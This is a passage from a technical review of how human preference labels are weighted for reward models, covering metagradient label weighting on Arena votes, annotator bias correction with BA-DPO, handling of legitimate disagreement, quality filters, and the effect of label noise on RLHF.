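Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i, which for a reward model is −log σ(Δ). The outer optimisation searches for the non-negative weights w that minimise the trained model θ*(w)'s average loss on the expert labels.

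A developer can solve the outer problem using the metagradient, which gives the rate at which the expert loss changes as each label's weight rises. The developer can calculate it for all the labels from a single training run. The developer could instead raise one weight slightly, retrain, check the expert loss, and repeat this for every label, but with 155,577 labels, that would take 155,577 training runs for one adjustment of the weights.

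For one training step, a label's metagradient is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the label's loss gradient and the expert loss gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the metagradient is negative, so giving the label more weight lowers the expert loss.

Suppose a reward model scores responses as a × accuracy + b × length, with a and b starting at 0. It trains on three training labels in one step with a learning rate of 1. There is also one expert label, in which the chosen response is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than the other. If the training labels have equal weights, the first two in the table cancel each other on accuracy, so the step gives a = 0 and b = 1, and the model rewards only length. It scores the expert's choice one point below the alternative, for an expert loss of 1.31.

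The developer subtracts each metagradient from the label's weight, replaces negative weights with 0, and repeats the training step from the start.

| Response chosen in the training label | First metagradient | Weight after 1 update | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, equally long | −0.37 | 1.37 | 1.60 | 2.08 |
| Less accurate, longer | +0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally accurate, longer | +0.37 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0 |
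| *Expert loss* | | *0.65* | *0.44* | *0.30* |

The second label favours a less accurate response, and its weight falls to 0 after two updates. The third label may be sound, but its weight also ends at 0, only because the one expert label happened to favour a shorter response.

### Following the effect through a whole training run

A label's effect on the finished model can differ from its effect one step later. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, give the metagradient for a model that has finished training:

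−gᵢ · H⁻¹ · g_expert

The two gradients are the same as before, but taken at the trained parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the training data barely constrain the model. The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. For a model with half a billion parameters, H would also have 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries.

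Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, introduced an efficient way to calculate the derivative through the training steps themselves. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use it to weight preference labels for reward models:

1. They give every label a weight of 1.
2. They train the reward model for one segment, typically 5–10% of a full run.
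3. They calculate how the expert loss at the end of the segment depends on the weights, and adjust the weights.
4. They train the next segment with the new weights. After a full run they reset the model, keep the weights and start again, usually for five to fifteen runs.

Dividing training into segments means that learning the weights takes less compute, because the weights change several times per run. But when Driss and colleagues shortened the segments to about one training step, performance fell significantly. They suggest that this may explain some earlier negative results, since Ren and colleagues and others looked only one or a few steps ahead.

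Changing the weights while the model is still training can also concentrate them on a few examples. Ivanova and Ablin fitted a simple model to data from two groups, only one of which resembled the test data. When they retrained the model fully after each change of weights, the examples in the relevant group received nearly equal weights and those in the other group almost none. When they updated the model and the weights together, only a few examples kept any weight, and the model's error rose. The problem was worse when the weights changed quickly. A developer can detect it with Kish's effective sample size, which falls sharply when a few labels hold most of the weight.

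### What the weights did on 155,577 Arena votes

Driss and colleagues took their training data from Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts and vote for the better one. After removing ties and longer conversations, they had 155,577 labels. They had two target sets:

- *STEM* has 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding. Some labels come from annotators with a relevant degree or software experience, and others record which of two solutions is mathematically correct.
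- *Expert* has 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated prompts in specialised fields.

The separate test sets contained 6,796 STEM and 547 Expert comparisons. The reward model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters.

The loss on the STEM test set was 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned weights. A model that always gives both responses a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little from Arena votes that helped it with STEM questions. If a model is perfectly calibrated and equally confident about every comparison, a loss of 0.663 means it is right about 62% of the time, and 0.557 means about 75%. The real gain in accuracy could be smaller, because a model can also lower its loss by becoming less overconfident.

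All seven authors are affiliated with Arena or a company called Hiddenweights, and both would probably benefit if developers adopted the method. The paper is a preprint. It tests only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained with the better scores would give better answers.

### Weighting labels compared with discarding them

A developer could instead estimate how much each label helps on the expert set and discard the least helpful ones. Driss and colleagues compared their learned weights with three such methods: TRAK, TracIn and influence functions. TRAK did best of the three, with a STEM loss of 0.619 when it kept 90% of the labels. The learned weights reached 0.578 in this comparison and also beat the best selection method on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033.

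These margins are small, and Driss and colleagues ran each selection setting only once. With the same training and target data, the weighted loss was 0.557 in their main experiment and 0.578 here, so differences in setup can change the loss by about 0.02. The result was consistent across four training sets, which is better evidence than any single margin.

Training on only the top 10% of labels produced losses above 1 with all three selection methods, far worse than always predicting 50%. Annotators had preferred the shorter response in 81% of the labels that TracIn kept, compared with 40% of those in the full dataset. The reward model may therefore have learned to judge answers by their length, as in the toy example, but favouring short ones. Driss and colleagues call this a plausible explanation but did not test whether length caused the losses.

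Learning the weights takes much more compute than ordinary training. On 77,000 labels, dataweighting needed 58 GPU-hours to outperform every less compute-intensive method tested. When compute is limited, TRAK or a similar method may be the better choice.

### Do the weights measure accuracy or relevance?

A label can receive a high weight because it is correct or because it concerns the right subject. An accurate vote on a poem may do little to help a model judge mathematics. The drop in STEM loss reflects both the accuracy of the labels and their subject.

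One of the experiments suggests that relevance accounts for much of it. Instead of learning a separate weight for each label, Driss and colleagues learned a rule that calculates the weight from numerical representations (embeddings) of the prompt and the two responses. The rule is

w = log(1 + exp(a·φ + b))

where φ joins the three embeddings into one list of 4,608 numbers, and a and b are learned. Inside the exponential, the prompt and each response make separate contributions that simply add up. The rule can recognise a coding question or a certain style of answer, but it has no direct way to check whether an answer fits its question. It nevertheless did about as well as separate weights when the training data were 45,000 Arena votes with up to 2,000 STEM labels added. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that much of the benefit came from finding suitable subjects and styles rather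 than from catching annotators' mistakes.

Such a rule can weight new labels without further metagradients. *DataRater* (2025), an earlier method, can do the same for any piece of training data, and it uses the learned values to filter or reweight data so that training is more efficient. Driss and colleagues learned their rule from 45,000 Arena votes and 5,000 STEM labels, then applied it to all 155,577 votes. They learned it with a half-billion-parameter reward model, but it also improved on equal weighting for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Weights learned separately for each label also carried over to the larger models, but only for labels that already had one.

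### Bots and synthetic labels

The bot experiments test more directly whether the weights can detect bad labels. Driss and colleagues mixed 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary votes, and used the Expert set as the target. With equal weights, the flagged votes could make the reward model worse, especially when there were few ordinary votes. Learned weights restored its performance in almost all the mixtures. The weights of the flagged votes drifted down during training, although the method had no access to Arena's flags.

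Real bot votes are a better test than labels that researchers reversed at random. But Arena had already caught these bots, and some may differ from human voters in obvious ways. The result doesn't show how well the weights would detect a careless annotator, or a careful one with a subtle bias.

Driss and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, choose the better response in each Arena comparison. Its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. They then trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other comparisons, and on both together:

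- With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss on the Expert test set. The mixture did better than the Gemini labels alone but worse than the human ones.
- With learned weights, the Gemini labels came much closer to the human ones, and the mixture did best of all.

A developer who adds cheap synthetic labels without weighting them can therefore make a reward model worse. However, the test favours human labels, because the Expert set also consists of Arena users' votes. If Gemini and the voters disagree about style, the test counts Gemini's label as wrong even when it is defensible.

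Driss and colleagues support the experiment with a proof about linear regression, in which half of the training labels contain a small systematic error and the rest are correct. As the training set grows, a procedure that uses at least four correctly labelled examples to pick the best subset of the training data becomes perfectly accurate. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the same few examples leaves a lasting error. So few examples are enough because only two of the model's coefficients matter in the limit. The proof assumes a search through every subset of a given size, which no developer could carry out. The proof shows that choosing among existing labels can take less expert data than retraining a model to remove a bias, but it doesn't show how much expert data a real reward model needs.

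### Expert labels as a target or as training data

A developer with expert labels could also simply train on them. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) compared this approach, on language tasks, with methods that use a small set of clean labels to guide training on noisy ones. Fine-tuning directly on the clean labels gave better results in almost all cases, and for most datasets this required little more than ten labels per class.

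Driss and colleagues combined about 33,000 Arena votes with a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the 6,796 STEM labels. They compared using all the STEM labels for training, using all of them to set the weights, and using 250 to set the weights and the rest for training. Splitting the labels gave the lowest test loss for every amount of STEM labels. The 250 labels were about 15% of the smallest set, which had 1,699 labels, and under 4% of the largest.

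This is good evidence that a few hundred expert labels can be more useful as a target for learning the weights than as extra training data, but it is weaker evidence against fine-tuning on them. As Driss and colleagues describe the test, the version without learned weights mixed the STEM labels with the Arena votes, and the STEM labels made up only 5% to 17% of the data. A developer who valued the STEM labels would probably count each one several times, or train on the Arena votes first and the STEM labels last. *Weaker Than You Think* suggests that training on the STEM labels last would be hard to beat.

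The expert labels used to learn the weights can't also provide a fair test of the finished model, because the weights are chosen to lower the loss on those labels. A developer therefore needs at least two separate sets of expert labels, plus a third for deciding when to stop training.

### Overfitting to the experts

The target set has 3,000 Expert labels for 155,577 weights, or about 52 weights per label. The weights can therefore fit chance patterns in the target set, as in the toy example. When Driss and colleagues trained on all the Arena votes with the Expert set as target, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the loss on the target set. They saw the same pattern in the two largest bot mixtures.

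To limit overfitting, they stopped training at the point where the loss was lowest on another 100 expert comparisons. If the loss on individual comparisons has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over this small sample has a standard error of 0.05, about half the headline gain. Choosing between versions of the same model is more precise, because every version is tested on the same 100 comparisons. Using a rule with a few thousand parameters, or one weight per annotator, would also reduce the risk of overfitting.

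A larger target set reduces overfitting but doesn't make up for a poor choice of examples. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), poorly calibrated weights may overemphasise narrow signals and make a model less general. If the experts all judge mathematical correctness, nothing in their labels will raise the weight of votes that reflect clarity or tact. Whoever assembles the expert set therefore decides which qualities the reward model will score highly.

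The name of the Expert target set can be misleading because it describes the prompts rather than the voters. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model tags a prompt as "expert" if its wording suggests specialised knowledge. About 5.5% of prompts receive the tag, and LMArena expects the tags to be noisier than those of hired experts. A later LMArena post, *Studying the Frontier*, describes the prompts as coming from "expert users", but nobody checks the voters' qualifications, so a student who pastes in an advanced exam question would be included. The Expert results therefore show that weights can fit votes on difficult prompts, while the STEM results are closer to a test of expert judgement.

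Driss and colleagues also learned weights from a ranking instead of labels, choosing them so that the reward model's average scores would rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's votes. They measured the match on held-out chatbots using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. Over nine sets of these chatbots, the median was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights learned from the ordinary loss and 0.95 with weights learned from the ranking. A reward model can rank chatbots well on average and still misjudge many individual answers, so this result matters more for evaluation than for RLHF.

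### From label weights to annotator scores

Driss and colleagues weight labels without using annotators' identities. If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer could average the learned weights of each person's labels to score that person's reliability. This is an inference from their method, and they did not test it.

The simple average would mix reliability with subject matter. With a STEM target, a careful annotator who labelled only recipes would score poorly. Comparing labels for the same pair of responses is fairer, and MultiPref allows this because four annotators label each pair. When the model scores the two responses equally, votes for opposite responses have metagradients of equal size and opposite sign. The difference between the learned weights then shows whose choice fits the expert set better, and the effect of the subject largely cancels out. A developer could average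 these differences for each annotator.

Averages over few labels would be unreliable and would need shrinkage, like the reliability scores that Huang and colleagues estimated. To compare crowd workers with experts, the developer should average within each person first and then across people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* does this with rating gaps so that the annotators with the most labels don't dominate the group's average.

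A developer could also learn one weight per annotator from the start. The metagradient of an annotator's weight is the sum of the metagradients of their labels. MultiPref would then need 227 weights instead of 41,844. Researchers have learned weights for other groups of data. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) learns one for each dataset that goes into a reward model, using several validation sets as targets. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns one for all the chosen responses in a preference dataset and another for all the rejected ones, with the expectation that the chosen group will receive the larger weight.

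Either kind of score would measure how useful a person's labels are for one target, not how likely the labels are to be right. An accurate annotator whose labels repeat what the model has already learned from others may have metagradients near 0 and so gain no weight. Before using the scores in a formula such as 2p − 1, a developer would have to check them against the annotators' results on gold items.

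## Shared bias and legitimate disagreement

Reliability scores count any disagreement with the reference answer as a mistake. If most annotators share a bias, the reference usually contains it too, and the least biased annotators look unreliable. If annotators disagree because they want different things from an assistant, those in the minority look unreliable no matter how carefully they judge. Collecting more labels of the same kind solves neither problem.

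### How agreement rewards a shared bias

Suppose one response in each comparison is much longer, and the longer one is better half the time. A careful annotator is right 80% of the time. Most of the other annotators are equally skilled but also prefer longer responses. They are right on 96% of the comparisons where the longer response is better and 40% of those where the shorter one is better. In a large pool of such annotators, the majority always picks the longer response.

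| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Correct loss weight | Weight from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Annotator who likes length | 68% | 78% | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The careful annotator loses all influence. EM starts from the majority vote, so it begins with these scores and stays close to them.

Ferrara and colleagues tested whether shifting weight between annotators reduces a shared bias, in this case toward longer answers. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on MultiPref with an adapted version of Crowd-PrefRL, which gives less weight to the annotators whose labels the model fits worst. The model's answers averaged 289 tokens (pieces of words) before preference training and 386 after it, compared with 385 after ordinary DPO. With Group-DRO, which gives the worst-fit annotators more weight, answers averaged 390 tokens.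 Both methods lengthened answers by about 100 tokens, though the Crowd-PrefRL result comes from a single run.

### A parameter for bias

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), which Ferrara and colleagues proposed, gives annotator k a parameter θₖ for how strongly they favour an attribute that the developer has named, such as length. The loss is

−log σ(Δ + θₖd)

where d is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Take an annotator with θ = 1 and two responses with equal scores. If the annotator chooses the longer response, the label pushes the scores with a force of 0.27, because the bias already explains much of the choice. If they choose the shorter one, the force is 0.73. When the responses are about equally long, it is 0.50, as in ordinary DPO.

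Training estimates the θ values along with the language model, but the labels can't fully determine them. Suppose three annotators each compare copies of one answer that differ only in the name signed at the end. They choose the copy signed "Emily" 82%, 73% and 62% of the time, which corresponds to total preferences of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Two explanations fit equally well:

- The name adds nothing to the answer's quality, and the annotators' biases are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5.
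- The name makes the answer better by 1.0, and the biases are 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

Both explanations imply the same gaps between annotators. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, if comparisons that differ on the attribute link all the annotators, directly or through others, the labels determine the difference between any two annotators' biases but not the average bias. The second explanation is absurd for a name but plausible for length, since a longer answer may really be better.

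Something other than the votes therefore has to set the shared level. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model. The developer can instead set a target, such as signing half the answers with women's names. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative and say it should involve the people it affects. They also suggest using a few labels from annotators known to be unbiased, but they did not test this.

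The proof implies that a language model can absorb annotators' average bias but not their individual differences, because it is never given their identities. Using one θ for the whole pool produced practically the same model as using a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. Giving every annotator a separate θ with no shared average worked much worse, removing only 17% of DPO's lengthening on MultiPref, because each θ was estimated from few labels. The individual estimates are still useful for finding biased annotators. In a test with known biases, they correlated with the true values at 0.95 and 0.98.

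### Planted biases and real ones

For that test, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers from UltraFeedback and simulated 60 annotators who favoured names associated with women and with Black Americans. The reference models used each kind of name about half the time. After ordinary DPO, the half-billion-parameter model gave a probability of 0.96 to women's names and 0.99 to names associated with Black Americans. With BA-DPO, these probabilities were about 0.55 and 0.60. Across both attributes and two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. An automatic judge that scored the answers without their signatures found no loss in quality.

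The simulated annotators followed the same formula that BA-DPO fits, so this test was close to the best case for the method. BA-DPO also corrects only the biases that the developer declares. When the researchers declared the gender of the names but not the race, it removed 28% of the gender shift and almost none of the race shift.

In MultiPref pairs where one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, 73% of the labels favored the longer response. Ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in the smaller model and 68 in an 8-billion-parameter one, and BA-DPO removed 45–51% of this increase.

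Nobody knows how much of the lengthening BA-DPO should have removed. As a second check, the researchers compared how well each model predicted unseen labels on pairs that differed in length and on pairs that didn't. With ordinary DPO, the smaller model was 13 percentage points better on pairs that differed in length, and the larger model was 9 or 10 points better. BA-DPO cut this advantage to between 0 and 5 points. R-DPO, a stronger length penalty, removed more tokens but reversed the advantage, which suggests that it had taught the models to favour short answers.

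The reference models may already have contained some of the bias, because the researchers had fine-tuned them on the majority's choice in each comparison, which was often the longer response. BA-DPO's default would not correct that part of the bias.

### Experts share biases too

Gold items expose a crowd's bias only if the experts who wrote the answer key don't share it. Two of the four people who labelled each MultiPref comparison were experts. If each group supplied half the labels on pairs that differed in length, and experts had no preference for length, crowd workers would have had to choose the longer response 96% of the time to produce the overall rate of 73%. Both groups probably favoured longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues do not report the two groups separately, but anyone with the dataset could.

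Experts may also have biases that come from their training. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how the field builds "ground truth" from annotations, describes tasks in which experts judge whether a simplified text is easy enough for people with intellectual disabilities. The experts frequently overestimate what those readers understand. Adding more experts wouldn't correct this, because they tend to err in the same direction, and the intended readers would be better judges.

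The label "expert" can mean a graduate degree, as in MultiPref, or just a vote on a difficult prompt, as in the Expert set that Driss and colleagues used. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which builds reward models for text, images and other media, relied on a small group of PhD students and discarded 15% of the samples because the students could not agree on the better response. The researchers argue that written criteria for each comparison limit the effect of cultural differences. This is plausible when the criteria are well specified, but agreement among similar people is weak evidence that others would agree.

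### Seven annotators against three

Legitimate disagreement causes a different failure. Suppose ten annotators compare answers to moral questions. In each comparison, response A gives the assistant's own opinion and response B sets out several positions. Seven annotators always choose A and three always choose B, even when they see the same comparison again.

EM takes the majority's choice as the true answer, so it gives the seven an accuracy of 100% and the three an accuracy of 0%, which makes the three's log-odds weight minus infinity. Shrinkage makes the weights finite but doesn't change their sign. With 50 comparisons and the Beta distribution used earlier (α = 14, β = 6), the seven get an accuracy of 91% and a vote weight of 2.37, and the three get 20% and −1.39. A negatively weighted vote for B counts as support for A, so the three's votes make a 7–3 split look unanimous.

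The same happens in training. With equal weights, the reward gap settles at log(7/3) = 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference for A. Under the flip model, an η of 0.2 for the three dissenting annotators reverses their labels, so every label now favours A and the gap keeps growing. A negative trust value has the same effect. RGPO can hide the split without reversing any votes. Its consistency weight for a 7–3 vote is 0.56 if all ten annotators count equally, but 0.88, the same as for a unanimous vote, if the three have a reliability of 0.

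Real datasets mix such questions with factual ones. Suppose all ten annotators are always right on the factual comparisons and split 7–3 on the contested ones. The scores of the three then depend only on the mix:

| Contested share of comparisons | Estimated accuracy of the three | Loss weight | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
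| 60% | 40% | −0.20 | −0.41 |

When 40% of the comparisons are contested, the three annotators lose four-fifths of their influence on factual questions too, even though they answer all of those correctly. Adding more contested comparisons lowers their scores further, even if they judge the same way as before.

High agreement among low-scoring annotators can reveal the problem. Two annotators who are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 52% of comparisons, but the three low scorers agree on all of them. This shows that their answers have a common cause, which could just as easily be a shared misunderstanding or bias as a shared value. To find out which it is, the developer has to ask them why they chose as they did.

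### When experts should count for more

The case for giving experts' feedback more weight is strongest when evidence can settle the question. A programmer can run the code, and a doctor can recognise a dangerous dose in a well-written answer. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT and the learned weights of Driss and colleagues both use some people's judgement as the standard for the rest.

Safety is a further argument, because one kind of mistake can be much worse than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about harm ratings, and their more consistent annotators were also stricter. Wrongly rating a request for sabotage instructions as harmless may matter more than wrongly refusing a student's request. Most untrained annotators may not know which instructions would work.

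The case against relying on experts is strongest for contested values, which knowledge cannot settle. A nuclear engineer can tell whether a set of instructions would damage a reactor. But engineers have no special authority over how many harmless questions an assistant should refuse to prevent one harmful answer, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe alignment as partly a political question about whose judgements count as human values. *The Consensus Trap* warns that when users have no say in judging quality, models can look technically better while being less useful to them.

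Experts are also rarely a cross-section of the public, and datasets often don't include information about their annotators. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets in which people judge how good an argument is. Only five used annotators chosen to meet a standard such as national representation or political balance, and few included any description of their annotators' backgrounds.

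Many comparisons involve both factual questions and value judgments. A developer can separate them by collecting a label for each aspect of a comparison, such as truthfulness or harmlessness, as MultiPref did. Giving experts more weight makes sense for truthfulness and the factual part of harmlessness, but for the overall preference on a contested question, it mostly replaces one group's values with another's.

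### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative is a soft label, which records the share of annotators on each side. For a 7–3 vote, the loss is

−0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ)

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer response A to response B, and the reward model is trained on a soft label of 0.7. The loss is lowest when the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by Δ = 0.85, so the model learns to predict that 70% of people prefer A. Majority voting would have discarded the three votes for B. Training on all ten individual labels with equal weights gives the same result as the soft label.

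Soft labels preserve disagreement in the reward model but not in the language model's answers. The exact solution from which DPO is derived multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap between them. With the common setting β = 0.1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by about 4,800. If training reached that solution, a model that started out giving A and B equally often would almost never give B. A developer who wants to serve the three annotators who preferred B therefore has to do more than record their votes in soft labels.

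*Group-specific reward models* learn a separate score for each group, so the seven and the three each get a model that represents them. Users could then choose between the resulting assistants. This approach needs enough labels from every group and a way to identify the groups, which is hard to do automatically. Ferrara and colleagues tested EM-DPO, which sorts annotators into types according to how they vote. Their data had three built-in classes of 20 annotators each, but the method put 54–58 of the 60 into one type.

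*Distributional reward models* predict a range of scores for a response instead of one number. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues published an influential version in 2024. Suppose seven people score a response +1 and three score it −1, while all ten score another response +0.4. Both average 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.92 for the first and 0 for the second. The spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, but a developer could use it to make the assistant answer divided questions more cautiously or present several views.

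*Jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of voters explicit. A model learns to predict how each annotator would judge a new item, and the developer decides who sits on the jury. Other people can see that decision and object to it. A jury of five people from each side would split 5–5 on the moral questions above, however many labels each side had supplied. The main technical risk is that the model will poorly predict the views of annotators who supplied few labels.

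These methods assume that the labels express real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising a model to them. Developers therefore still have to remove careless answers, which is hard to do without also removing dissenters.

### Whom quality filters remove

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well filters separate dissenters from spammers. They found only two suitable public datasets that still contained the spammers' answers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey in which 40 of 207 workers were spammers. The researchers ranked people by three common measures: average agreement with others, a quality score called CrowdTruth, and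 MACE, a relative of the Dawid-Skene model. They then removed the lowest scorers.

On the survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety data, MACE and average agreement were slightly more accurate than keeping everyone, but only when they removed less than about 10% of annotators, and they did best when they removed 2–4%. Filters that removed more than about 5% generally moved average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators and made opinions look more uniform.

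The filters failed because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the group more often than an honest dissenter does. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as time spent and test questions with indisputable answers. They did not report which demographic groups the filters removed.

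Direct evidence about groups is limited and mixed. Ghafouri and colleagues failed to predict inconsistency from demographic traits, which is evidence against large group effects, but smaller ones could still matter. Women's inconsistency ratio was 0.044 higher than men's. This difference could be chance, but it equals about half the standard deviation between annotators. If it were real, a filter that removed the more inconsistent half of a pool with equal numbers of women and men would remove about 60% of the women and 40% of the men.

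Surveys outside AI have found that some groups are more likely than others to fail attention checks, which are questions that test whether people are reading. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 24% of the participants who reached the second check failed it. Failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. The researchers note that younger, male and less educated people typically fail more often. In *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts*, a psychology study of American undergraduates, the 65 people excluded (50 of them for failing attention checks) were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern than the 138 who stayed, though the groups were small. Neither study collected preference labels.

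Projects that aim to represent many views also use such checks. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) kept 1,095 participants after removing about a quarter of its recruits. The demographic table covers only those who completed the study, so it can't show whether the checks removed some groups more than others.

A fixed cutoff can turn a small difference in error rates into a large difference in removal rates. Suppose a project removes anyone who fails two or more of ten attention tests. If careful annotators misread 5% of the tests in their own language, the project removes 9% of them. If a poor translation raises the error rate to 10% for speakers of another language, the project removes 26% of those annotators.

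*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) built a preference dataset for people with differing values. The team removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks, and sensibly also examined the results for groups of 500 annotators who shared a country and language. If a whole group does badly, a problem with the test or its translation is a more likely cause than carelessness by all 500 people.

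### A check before training

A developer can look for both problems before training a model:

1. *Sort a sample of comparisons.* Two people with different backgrounds decide whether looking something up, running a program or doing a calculation could settle which response is better. If both say yes, the comparison is checkable. Otherwise it is contested.
2. *Measure reliability on checkable comparisons only.* In the earlier example, the three dissenters then score 100%.
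3. *Give careful annotators equal weight on contested comparisons.* Easy test questions can identify people who aren't reading. Hard factual questions shouldn't decide who has a say about values, because they would take influence from people with less education.
4. *Measure known biases with and without the weights.* If the longer response wins 60% of the votes with equal weights and 68% with reliability weights, the weighting may be rewarding length. Checkable comparisons show whether the longer responses really were better.
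5. *Compare weights between languages and groups.* If Polish speakers supply 10% of the labels but have half the average weight of everyone else, their share of the total weight falls to about 5%.

Some existing data allow the language comparison. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a public set of 135,634 Arena votes includes 126 detected languages. Most are probably too rare to analyse separately, so the paper groups them into English, Polish, Russian, Chinese and other. Because learned weights also reflect subject matter, the developer should compare languages within the same subject.

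A small difference in average weight between two groups of annotators may be due to chance. With 40 annotators in each group and a standard deviation of 0.2 in their weights, for example, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.09.

If a larger gap appears only on contested comparisons, it probably reflects different values or a different reading of the criteria, and the developer should not use it to reduce anyone's influence. If it also appears on checkable comparisons, the annotators may lack the relevant knowledge, or the gold items may be unfair to them. Psychologists test for unfair items with differential item functioning, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for preference data. It compares people from two groups who have the same overall score and looks for individual questions that one group fails more often. Native speakers should check the wording and answer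 key of those questions before the developer reduces any annotator's weight because of them.

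## Testing what the weighting did to the final model

Checking the weights before training cannot show whether they will improve the model's answers, because both the reward model and policy training, the final stage of RLHF, can magnify or hide an annotator's mistakes.

### How a scoring error reaches the answers

The exact solution for policy training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), apart from a constant. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model scores all answers to a prompt equally, except for one bad kind that it mistakenly scores 0.7 points higher. If that kind made up one in 1,000 answers before training, it makes up about half afterwards. If the model had scored it 0.7 points lower instead, its share would have fallen to about one in a million, and nobody would notice the change. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise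 argues that policy training amplifies the errors a reward model learns from noisy labels.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which scoring errors matter, using a simplified model with a single prompt:

- *Harmful errors* give a bad answer a high score. Even a middling score can do harm if the model writes the bad answer more often than the best one, because training can stall there.
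- *Benign errors* involve answers that the model almost never writes, or bad answers whose scores are wrong but still below the model's average.
- *Beneficial errors* give too low a score to a common, mediocre answer, which steers the model towards better ones.

Two equally accurate annotators can therefore affect the final model very differently. Regularly preferring a common but misleading kind of answer can do much more damage than misranking two bad answers.

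### What label errors cost

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong labels harm training. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat responses, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as better, except in a chosen share of pairs, from 5% to 50%, where they reversed the label. They then trained the language model on these labels with DPO and counted how often its answers scored higher than those it wrote before training. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

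Below 30% noise, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The loss of up to 30 points that the paper's abstract mentions occurred only above 40% noise. Training on labels with 45% noise still improved the model, and only completely random labels made it worse.

This pattern probably arises from how noise reduces the value of labels on close comparisons. By the formula (2p − 1)², 100,000 labels are worth 64,000 perfect ones at 10% noise, 16,000 at 30%, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. A developer with plenty of labels can lose most of this value before the model gets much worse.

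Real datasets are hard to place on this curve. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% noise in Anthropic's 2022 data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a human survey of 100 randomly chosen labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which 13 were wrong and 18 were ties. If weighting has the same effect as cutting noise from 30% to 27%, the results of Gao and colleagues suggest a gain of under 3 points. Tests of weighting therefore have to detect small differences.

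Later experiments show that the harm from labelling errors also depends on the data and on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between three kinds of error, but none of the three favoured a particular feature such as length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels so that they favoured shorter responses. With at least 20% of the labels reversed, Dr.DPO, which is meant to resist noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. The HH_Golden experiment by Xu and colleagues showed that small amounts of noise can also be harmful.

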